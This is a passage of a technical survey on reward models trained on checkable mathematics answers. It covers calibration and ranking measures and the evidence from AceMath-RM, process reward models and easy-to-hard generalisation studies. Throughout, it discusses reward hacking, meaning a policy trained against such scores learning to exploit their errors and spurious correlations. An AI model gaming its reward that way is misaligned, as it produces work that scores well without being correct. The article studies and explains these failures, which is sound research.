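# Reward models trained on checkable answers: miscalibration and exploitable errors on harder and uncheckable tasks

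## What is a reward model trained on checkable answers, and why is it used beyond them?

A reward model is a model trained to score a language model's responses. Developers use the scores to choose among several responses, or as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a language model more likely to write the kinds of responses that earned higher rewards. Many reward models for mathematics and other reasoning tasks learn from problems whose final answers a program can check. Developers and researchers also apply them to harder problems, to answers in forms that the program fails to recognise, and to work that has no single right answer. The scores can be wrong in these cases, and a language model trained with these scores can learn to exploit the errors.

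### Preferences, checks and scores

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns probabilities to possible responses, and training changes those probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the success of ChatGPT, the reward comes from people's preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on those preferences. Third, they optimise the policy by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

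Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with a check. A *verifier* is whatever decides whether an answer is correct. A *rule-based verifier* is a fixed program that does this, for instance by comparing a solution's final answer with a reference answer or by running code against tests, and it normally returns 1 or 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reasoning model trained on such rewards. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had observed *reward hacking* in large-scale training, where the trained score rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The company did use them for general requests, where no program can judge helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement-learning stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. *What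 Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, likewise recommends making the task verifiable if at all possible and accepting a learned reward for tasks where this mostly isn't possible, such as open-ended helpfulness.

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which requires labels for the steps. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgment as text, often after some written reasoning. A reward model is *outcome-trained* if its labels come from checking final answers. As Lambert points out, these labels do not capture errors of reasoning, because a faulty argument that ends in the right number counts as correct.

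### From scores to a changed policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and so changes the responses that the reward model scores. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its distribution away from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the training. The weight on this penalty can be very small. In *DeepSeek-R1* it was 0.001, and the company replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

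Much recent training on reasoning is *group-relative*. The best-known algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt, and each response's *advantage* is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_r$ is their standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a problem and only the first is right. A rule-based verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

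If all four solutions are wrong, the verifier returns four zeros, every reward equals the mean, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A scalar reward model would still give the four solutions different scores. Scores of 6, 2, 1 and −1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.55, which gives advantages of +1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. The top-scored solution, though wrong, is reinforced almost as strongly as the right one was with the verifier in the earlier group. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the advantages, because the mean would also rise by 10.

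### How to build an outcome-trained reward model: AceMath-RM

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical method for training these reward models in detail. NVIDIA released the resulting models, AceMath-RM, in December 2024 in versions with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, and later experiments on reward hacking in mathematics use the smaller one.

The team began with about 350,000 mathematics problems and collected four solutions to each problem from each of 14 language models, weak and strong, to capture many kinds of mistake. A rule-based toolkit then marked each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with a reference answer from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each label therefore records whether the toolkit judged the answer to match GPT-4o-mini's, which is close to, but not the same as, whether the answer is correct.

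Programs of this kind are known to mark correct solutions as wrong when they fail to recognise equivalent answers, such as ½, 1/2 and 0.5. To keep such solutions out of the incorrect set, Liu and colleagues ranked all candidates with an older reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, and sampled only from the 14 highest-scored correct solutions and the 14 lowest-scored incorrect ones. This improved the result slightly over random sampling. However, when a problem has many incorrect solutions, this method also removes from the training data the truly incorrect ones that the older model scored highest, along with the mislabelled ones.

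The team discarded every problem whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. Each remaining problem had six solutions, with some of each kind. The team also added short answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions, because the reward model had to handle terse solutions. It added its own AceMath language models' solutions to 30,000 problems, because the reward model was meant to judge those models' work. The final set contained 356,000 problems.

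The reward model itself is a language model with one extra linear layer, which turns the internal representation of the last token into a single number. Training fits that number with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that response *i* beats response *j* as

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

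where *r* is the score. For a problem *x* with *k* correct solutions *y*⁺ and 6 − *k* incorrect solutions *y*⁻, the loss averages over every pairing of a correct with an incorrect one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)} \sum_{y^+,\, y^-} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y^+) - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the correct solution outscores the incorrect one by 2 points, and 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of correct solutions relative to incorrect ones. Any feature of the text that separates correct from incorrect solutions can help do this, even one unrelated to mathematics.

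The loss depends only on differences between the scores of solutions to the same problem. As Lambert notes, adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training therefore doesn't make a score of 3 on one problem equivalent to a score of 3 on another, and neither score is a probability that the solution is correct. Lambert reserves the term "outcome reward model" for a different design, which predicts at each token whether the solution will be correct, and classes a model fitted to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, although both kinds are trained on outcomes.

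Liu and colleagues tested the models by best-of-8 selection on seven benchmarks, with responses from eight language models. Taking the most common of the eight answers solved 65.0% of problems on average. The 7-billion-parameter AceMath-RM solved 67.4% and the larger version 69.5%, while a perfect selector would have solved 77.2%. The small model closed a fifth of the gap between voting and a perfect selector, and the large one closed a little over a third. The team also trained a variant of the large model as a plain right-or-wrong classifier, whose output could be read as a probability. It did somewhat worse, at 68.7%.

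### Where the check fails

A reward model can be useful even when the program that labels its training data could supply the reward directly, because the program rejects many correct answers. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested three common rule-based verifiers on 750 responses from three language models to problems from HardVerify_Math, a 250-problem benchmark. The strictest verifier accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers, and the other two accepted 38.6% and 68.4%. All three almost never accepted a wrong answer.

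In their examples, verifiers rejected correct answers over small differences in format or notation. The strictest verifier rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the response had put it in a box, as models commonly do with final answers. Another rejected a correct list of ten integers because the response gave it in two boxes of five, and a correct family of functions because the response used the letters *c* and *d* where the reference had *a* and *b*. On the same 750 responses, AceMath-7B-RM, with any score of 1 or more counting as "correct", accepted 91.7% of the right answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones. A wrong response that passes as correct is called a *false positive*.

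The other reason is that some groups of responses provide almost no training signal, like the silent group in the numerical example. Tao and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing rewards leave the hardest prompts underused, since the policy's attempts at those prompts tend to fail together. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the same point about GRPO, noting that a group whose responses mostly share one score contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them were wrong. A graded score restores a signal in such groups. That signal is useful only if better attempts score higher, and the verifier can't be used to check this when every answer in the group is wrong.

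Developers also train policies on tasks where no verifier exists at all, and a recent technical report shows how one of them splits the work. StepFun, an AI company, built its model Step 3.5 Flash with a separate source of reward for each kind of task, as *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) sets out:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, instruction following, code | Rule-based verifiers |
| Science and mathematics | Model-based verifiers (language models that judge correctness) |
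| Open-ended requests | A generative reward model that compares the response with a fixed reference response |
| Search | A language model that scores how well the entities found match those sought |
| Research reports | A language model that applies a rubric |

StepFun preferred a language model to a rule for checking answers, even in science and mathematics, where correct answers exist. Over 450 training steps on an internal model, model-based verifiers beat the rule-based math-verify by 2.0% on average. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a smaller StepFun model that also handles images, attributes the preference to a language model's ability to handle odd formatting, recognise mathematically equivalent expressions, and mark down a right answer that rests on flawed reasoning.

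For open-ended requests such as writing and conversation, StepFun trained a generative reward model on pairs of responses with a known preference, rather than extending a mathematics reward model. The company converts the model's confidence into a win rate, which becomes the reward. It deducts from the reward for excessive length and sets it to zero for fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. These rules suggest that StepFun did not expect the preference score alone to penalise such faults reliably. StepFun also found that the reward model could reach the right verdict through bad reasoning, as can happen in mathematics when only outcomes are labelled, so it added a second model to penalise such cases during the reward model's training. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

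### Harder problems, other formats, no right answer

An outcome-trained reward model can leave its training data in three directions, and each removes something different.

Harder problems still have checkable answers in a familiar form, but correct solutions become rare and the mistakes in wrong ones are harder to spot. AceMath-RM's training data includes fewer of these problems by design, because the team dropped any problem that none of the sampled models could solve, as it had no correct solution to put in a pair.

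Other answer formats produce *hard-to-verify tasks*, which have a right answer that a rule-based verifier often fails to recognise, even if the problem itself is easy. Here the weakness is in the training labels, because the verifier that sorted the solutions into correct and incorrect misses right answers written in unusual forms.

*Non-verifiable tasks*, such as creative writing, have no single right answer to check against. A reward model trained to distinguish right final answers from wrong ones therefore has no correctness to measure on these tasks, and one can only check whether its scores happen to agree with what readers value.

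Success in one direction is weak evidence of success in the others. A reward model may correctly classify *cn* + *d* and *ax* + *b* as the same family of functions and still miss a subtle gap in an olympiad solution, and neither ability shows that it can pick the better of two short stories. The evidence often mixes the directions. Half of HardVerify_Math consists of problems whose complicated answer formats cause rule-based verifiers to reject correct answers. The other half consists of problems that human experts found difficult and that a small language model solved less than 5% of the time. An overall score therefore cannot show whether difficulty or format caused an error. The "hard-to-verify" training set of Tao and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. It consists of problems on which a generated solution failed the rule-based verifier, either because it was oddly written or because it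 was wrong.

Tao and colleagues list a resulting concern among the limitations of their method, which uses a rule-based verifier's verdict to confine the reward model's scores to narrow bands. Because the reward model learned mainly from outcome-checked data, they write, it "can become miscalibrated on harder, non-verifiable formats", and the policy may still exploit "residual bias or spurious correlations" even with the scores confined. *Miscalibrated* means that a score, read as a probability, no longer matches how often responses with that score are correct. A *spurious correlation* is a link between correctness and a feature, such as a tidy layout, that accompanied correct answers in the training data but did not make them correct.

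Their sentence does not distinguish between difficulty, format and the absence of a check. It also combines two claims that need separate evidence: that the scores lose their meaning away from the training data, and that constraining them leaves a bias that a policy can still exploit. The second does not follow from the first. If a reward model scored every response to an unfamiliar problem 10 points too high, it would be badly miscalibrated, but group-relative training would remove the excess when it subtracted the mean. A *ranking error*, where a worse response scores above a better one for the same prompt, remains after that subtraction. It also remains if the scores are constrained to a narrower band, which limits the reward that the worse response can collect but keeps the two responses in the same order.

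## Why do the scores go wrong on harder problems and unfamiliar formats?

Miscalibrated scores and ranking errors do different kinds of harm. Best-of-N sampling and group-relative training depend only on how responses to the same prompt compare, so they can tolerate some kinds of miscalibration that would make a rule such as "accept anything above 0.8" accept or reject the wrong responses.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

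Suppose a reward model gives response *l* a score $\hat{y}_l$ between 0 and 1, and let $y_l$ be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference over *n* responses:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_l - y_l)^2$$

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts responses with similar scores into bins, compares each bin's average score with the share of its responses that are correct, and averages the gaps. Each bin counts in proportion to its number of responses, $n_b$:

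$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average score}_b - \text{share correct}_b\big|$$

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

These measures can disagree completely. Take ten responses, six right and four wrong, and two ways of scoring them:

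| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every response | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for each right response, 0.8 for each wrong one | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing a response. The other scores are badly overconfident about the wrong responses, but best-of-N would still pick a right one every time. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that binned measures such as ECE can favour a model that always gives the same average score. For the same reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report ECE but base their comparisons on the Brier score and the similar log-loss.

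An AUROC also depends on which responses it compares. Suppose a reward model gave higher scores on easier problems, but gave every response to the same problem the same score. Its AUROC would be above 0.5 over a mixed set of problems but exactly 0.5 within each problem, and its scores would provide no signal for group-relative training.

### The constant that training leaves open

Bradley–Terry training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, express this by calling two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

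$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$$

Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same best policy when training maximises the reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. That policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $f(x)$ multiplies the exponential and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so nothing changes.

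Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to each other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows such comparisons, but AceMath-RM's loss compares only solutions to the same problem.

Reading these scores as probabilities can be misleading. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, on responses to the PPE benchmark. Applying the sigmoid function σ to its raw scores gave a predicted correctness rate of 90% where the actual rate was 47%.

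Subtracting the group mean removes the constant but not every error. Write the score of response *i* as $r_i = q_i + c + e_i$, where $q_i$ is the score it deserves, *c* is the constant for the prompt and $e_i$ is an error specific to the response. Then

$$r_i - \bar{r} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (e_i - \bar{e})$$

Suppose four solutions deserve scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, but the reward model adds 10 to every score and overrates the third solution by a further 2. The scores are then 11, 10, 12 and 10. Subtracting their mean removes the constant and leaves +0.25, −0.75, +1.25 and −0.75, so training still reinforces the wrong third solution more than the correct first one.

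### AceMath-RM on hard-to-verify problems

Tao and colleagues' test on HardVerify_Math shows the effect of applying one cut-off to many prompts. They tested the three rule-based verifiers, AceMath-7B-RM at a threshold of 1 and at three higher thresholds, and a model-based verifier on the same 750 responses. In the table, recall is the share of correct responses that a verifier accepts, precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts.

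| Verifier | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (rule-based) | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library (rule-based) | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| math_verify in verl (rule-based) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| general-verifier (language model) | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 1 or more | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 3 or more | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% |
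| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 5 or more | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of 7 or more | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

Raising the reward model's threshold from 1 to 7 lowers recall by 29 points and raises precision by only 11. At a threshold of 7, the reward model does worse on every measure than the best rule, the version of math_verify in the reinforcement-learning library verl. So the reward model has better recall than this rule only at lower thresholds, where it also makes most of its false positives.

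The published rates imply that about 51% of the 750 responses were correct, which makes it possible to work out how often responses in each band of scores were right:

| AceMath-7B-RM score | Share correct | σ(score) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 14% | below 0.73 |
| 1 to 3 | 38% | 0.73 to 0.95 |
| 3 to 5 | 53% | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 5 to 7 | 68% | 0.993 to 0.999 |
| 7 or more | 79% | above 0.999 |

Responses with higher scores were more often correct. Joining the four thresholds with straight lines gives an AUROC of roughly 0.80 over the whole set. But the scores would be far too high if read as probabilities, because about half of the responses scoring between 3 and 5 were wrong.

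This test cannot separate ranking errors from differences between prompts. A wrong response may score 7 because the reward model scored it above a correct response to the same problem, or because every response to that problem scored high. Only the first would harm group-relative training. Tao and colleagues also do not state how they decided which of the 750 responses were correct, and mistakes in those labels would affect every row of the table.

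In a separate analysis, the same team measured how well the reward model ranked responses within groups. They took all the responses from step 250 of a training run on easy-to-verify problems and computed an AUROC for each group that had both accepted and rejected responses. The mean was 0.79 and the median 0.92. In 56.8% of groups the AUROC was at least 0.9, but in 13.7% it was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance.

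A rule-based verifier produced the labels in this analysis. If it rejected a correct response that the reward model scored highly, the analysis counted this against the reward model. Using easy-to-verify problems makes such mistakes less common, but the figures then describe ranking on familiar formats and could be lower for hard-to-verify problems.

### Missing formats and flawed labels

These errors occur partly because the training data contain few examples of the new format. The loss constrains scores only for the kinds of response in the data, and scores for other kinds depend on how the network happens to generalise.

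AceMath-RM's training data probably lack correct solutions whose answers are in forms that the checking toolkit didn't recognise. A filter kept these mislabelled solutions out of the incorrect set but did not move them to the correct set.

Liu and colleagues added terse multiple-choice solutions, which cover one difference in style, but these account for only about 0.6% of the problems in the final set.

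More examples may not help if the reward model cannot check an answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested their company FuturixAI's *decision model*, a 26-billion-parameter language model that outputs the probability that a response is correct. Of the responses it scored above 0.9, between 87% and 94% were correct on MATH, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions), compared with 76% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 74% on programming problems. They attribute the gap to limits of the model's knowledge. For example, a model that reads code without running it can miss an edge case that makes the code fail a hidden test.

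Another proposed cause is that outcome labels mark solutions as correct even when wrong reasoning led to the right answer. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to give faulty arguments high scores, which would matter more on hard problems, where such arguments more often lead to wrong answers. The direct evidence suggests that right answers with wrong reasoning are rare in ordinary mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions and judge both the answer and the reasoning. The two judgments almost always agreed, whichever model had written the solution.

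The result was very different when models had to choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. The rate of correct choices with flawed explanations was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The difference is plausible because a guess between two options is right half the time, but a guess at a numerical answer is almost never right. These rates may be too high, because the researchers judged an explanation by its similarity to a human one, and a valid explanation can make different points. For AceMath-RM, the multiple-choice problems in the training data are the most likely source of right answers with wrong reasoning. The MATH-500 result may not hold for olympiad problems, because MATH-500 is fairly easy for current models.

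Labelling each step avoids crediting a whole solution for its answer, but the labels can be heavily skewed towards "correct". Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K, a widely used dataset, are labelled "correct", although only 14.2% of the full solutions are correct. A wrong solution often contains many sound steps before its first mistake. Models trained to classify single steps in such data tend to approve too many. On a benchmark of step errors, Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95.36% of the correct steps but caught only 30.66% of the wrong ones. By contrast, GenPRM-7B, a generative model, caught 73.92% of the wrong steps but accepted only 52.25% of the correct ones.

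### When few responses are correct

Harder problems also change the mix of responses, and this alone can make a score less trustworthy. If a share *p* of responses is correct, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times p}{\text{recall} \times p + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - p)}$$

If AceMath-7B-RM's acceptance rates at a threshold of 1 stayed the same but only one response in ten were correct, then out of 1,000 responses it would accept 92 of the 100 correct ones and 418 of the 900 wrong ones. Precision would fall from 67.7% to about 18%, or to about 9% if one response in twenty were correct. At a threshold of 7, precision would be about 28% and 15%, respectively.

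These illustrative figures assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay at the values Tao and colleagues found on a set where half of the responses were correct. On harder problems, the false-positive rate could rise because the mistakes are subtler, or fall because many attempts are obviously wrong.

Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem if the reward model only accepts or rejects. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for a reward model that accepts every correct response and a share α of wrong ones, the chance that best-of-N picks a correct response approaches

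$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as N grows. With *p* at 0.1 and α at 0.464, this limit is 19%. If the reward model instead rejected some correct responses but never accepted a wrong one, the chance would approach 100%. A graded score can do better than this limit, but only if correct responses score higher than wrong ones among those the reward model would accept.

The same change in the mix can make scores miscalibrated without changing how they rank responses. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on problems where half of the responses are correct, so the odds that a response with that score is correct are 9 to 1. If only one response in ten is correct, and the scores of right and wrong responses are otherwise distributed as before, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 1 to 1. Responses that score 0.9 are then correct only half the time. Every score is too high, but the responses stay in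 the same order.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's results come close to this pattern. They used the decision model as the reward for a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, in two runs. On the 5,584 problems of the main training set, its probabilities were slightly too low, with an ECE of 0.074 and an AUROC of 0.956. On the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed, the average score was 0.28, but only 17% of responses were correct. ECE rose to 0.11, while AUROC fell only to 0.89. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, which implies that about four in ten accepted responses were wrong.

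When right responses are scarce, it is also harder to rank one first, even for a reward model that compares pairs well. If a group has one right response and seven wrong ones, and each wrong response independently has a 10% chance of outscoring the right one, the right response comes first only 48% of the time. In the run on the main training set, groups with one right response among eight were the hardest that still offered a contrast between right and wrong. The decision model ranked the right response first in 59.3% of these groups, far above the 12.5% expected by chance, but in about four in ten the most strongly reinforced response was wrong.

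### Responses from a different policy

A reward model may also learn patterns specific to the language models that supplied its training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, trained process reward models by having a language model continue each partial solution 16 times and counting how often it reached the right answer. These labels depend on that model's ability, so a sound step that leads into algebra too hard for a weak model gets a low label, even if a stronger model could finish the solution.

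Zhang and colleagues also applied the reward models to stronger policies. OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B solves 66.2% of MATH500 problems with one attempt. Choosing among four attempts with their reward model raised this to 69.1%, but choosing among 64 gave only 70.4%. With a more conventional reward model, accuracy peaked at 69.3% with 16 attempts and fell to 68.3% with 64. The reward models thus transferred well enough to help, but had trouble selecting from larger sets of responses.

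Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on a weaker model's solutions learn to judge only that model's behaviour. But they saw a similar flattening on MATH500 when the policy was DeepSeek-math-7b-instruct, which had supplied the reward model's training data. Another possible explanation is that a larger pool of responses contains more wrong ones that could score highly by mistake, whichever model wrote them.

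Agnihotri and Kapoor's results show that a new policy does not necessarily ruin calibration. They had adjusted their decision model's probabilities using responses from four other language models, and the probabilities still fitted Qwen3-1.7B's responses fairly well on the main training set, but not on the harder problems. Both runs started from the same policy, so in this case difficulty harmed calibration more than the change of policy did.

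### How overconfident are process reward models?

Park and colleagues studied difficulty and policy together, on MATH500 and on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder American mathematics competition. Their policies were six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and eight continuations from the end of every step. They used the share of continuations that reached the right answer to estimate the chance of success from that step. They then compared this estimate with the score from a process reward model, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

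The reward model's scores were too high for all six policies, and usually more so on AIME. The table gives the Brier scores before and after the team fine-tuned the model to correct this.

| Policy | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
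| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

On AIME, overestimates accounted for at least 96% of the original squared error. For R1-Qwen-7B, the expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.508, so the scores differed from the actual success rate by about 51 percentage points on average.

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worst for weak policies and hard problems. Their MATH500 figures support this, with the largest errors for the two Llama models. On AIME, however, the errors were largest for the R1 models, including R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest policy there, which solved 14% of the problems with one attempt. The way a policy writes its solutions may therefore matter as well as its strength.

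Some of this overconfidence arises because a process reward model scores whether a partial solution is sound, while the study measures whether a particular policy will finish it correctly. A sound first step may deserve a high score even though a 1-billion-parameter policy will probably fail later. The reward model receives no information about which policy will continue, as Park and colleagues point out, so a single score cannot be right for all six policies.

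The team fine-tuned the model on 500 problems from the MATH training set, with success rates estimated in the same way. They trained a small set of added weights and replaced the single output with low, middle and high estimates. The true success rate should fall below these estimates 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. This method, called quantile regression, lets a user rely on the low estimate when caution matters.

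Calibration improved on AIME even though the fine-tuning used no AIME problems, but the Brier scores overstate the gain. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a reward model that always predicted failure would also have a Brier score close to zero. A variant of ECE that weights every bin equally, however few responses it holds, shows a smaller gain. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, the ordinary ECE fell from 0.284 to 0.078, but the equally weighted version fell only from 0.458 to 0.399. The corrected scores were therefore accurate for most partial solutions but still badly wrong in some bins with few responses. Because success on AIME is so rare, these are probably the bins with high scores, which matter most to a method that looks for the highest-scoring response.

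Simpler corrections worked less well. The team tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, and two methods that replace each score with the success rate observed for similar scores. All three can correct a reward model that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, as was nearly the case with Llama-3.2-1B. They usually failed on AIME, because the same score needed a different correction there. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) describes a later method that also uses the reward model's internal representation of the problem. This method improved on quantile regression for reward models whose ranking was already reliable.

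Better calibration had a practical use in deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - 0.99)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

rounded up. That is 7 attempts if *p* is 0.5 and 90 if it is 0.05. With the original scores, the formula called for about one attempt per problem, and Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of MATH500. With the calibrated scores it used 64% of the full budget of 64 attempts and solved 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached with the full budget.

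The calibrated scores only set the number of attempts in this test. The original reward model still chose among them, so the gain does not show that calibration improved the ranking. The original scores ranked Llama-3.2-1B's solutions well despite their poor calibration. Using them to choose among 64 solutions raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 22.6% to 47.6%. ReasonEval-7B, another process reward model, had better calibrated scores from the start, but using it to choose among 64 solutions from R1-Qwen-7B lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 75.6% to 62.8%.

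## How far does judgement learned on checkable tasks carry over?

A reward model can rank responses well even where its scores are badly calibrated, so it may stay useful well beyond the problems it was trained on. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that cannot solve a hard problem may still recognise a good attempt. A reward model also starts as a language model trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and ordinary prose, so training on checked answers may only need to teach it to judge responses using what it already knows.

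### From easy problems to harder ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested the first idea on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3, then used the reward models on levels 4 and 5. All the models were versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. Some reward models predicted whether the final answer was right, some judged each step, and some did both. Human annotators labelled the steps in one of the two training sets, PRM800K. The step labels in the other, Math-Shepherd, came from final answers.

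To choose an answer, the team mostly used weighted voting, in which each solution's vote is weighted by its score. This beat an ordinary majority vote, and by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of MATH500. A majority vote over 256 solutions, with policies of the same size trained on easy problems, reached at most 46.0%. Best-of-N, which picks the solution with the highest score, did worse than weighted voting, and Sun and colleagues suggest that it may have over-optimised the scores. If a wrong solution gets the highest score, best-of-N selects it, but a weighted vote can still choose a different answer that several solutions agree on.

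The gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter policies, with step labels derived from final answers. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Iterative DPO repeatedly trains the policy on pairs of its own responses, one better than the other.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond worked solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
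| PPO on easy problems, final-answer check only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% |

The published averages imply about 262 hard problems in the test set, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three more solved problems. PPO with the reward model solved only two more than PPO with a final-answer check on easy problems. For iterative DPO, adding the hard problems to the training set, with the reward model as their only source of reward, lowered accuracy on hard problems by more than five points. The reward model's judgement helped to choose among solutions, but it was therefore not reliably good enough to train on.

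Sun and colleagues also trained outcome reward models on the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, and used them to choose among solutions to harder ones. For the 34-billion-parameter model, picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised the share of interview-level problems fully solved from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the number of competition-level problems solved from zero to three out of 100.

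In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) studied a larger jump in difficulty, from grade-school word problems to competition mathematics. They trained reward models on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, starting from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model. Their generative version wrote out a check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No", and its score was the probability of "Yes" averaged over 32 checks. Another language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the training checks with the help of a reference solution, and the team kept only those that reached the right verdict.

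Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 28% of MATH500 with one attempt. When the generative reward model chose among 32 attempts, the figure rose to 44.6%. A conventional reward model trained on the same grade-school problems also helped, but the generative one needed 6.4 times fewer solutions to match its best result. The team found the same order on the mathematics sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice test:

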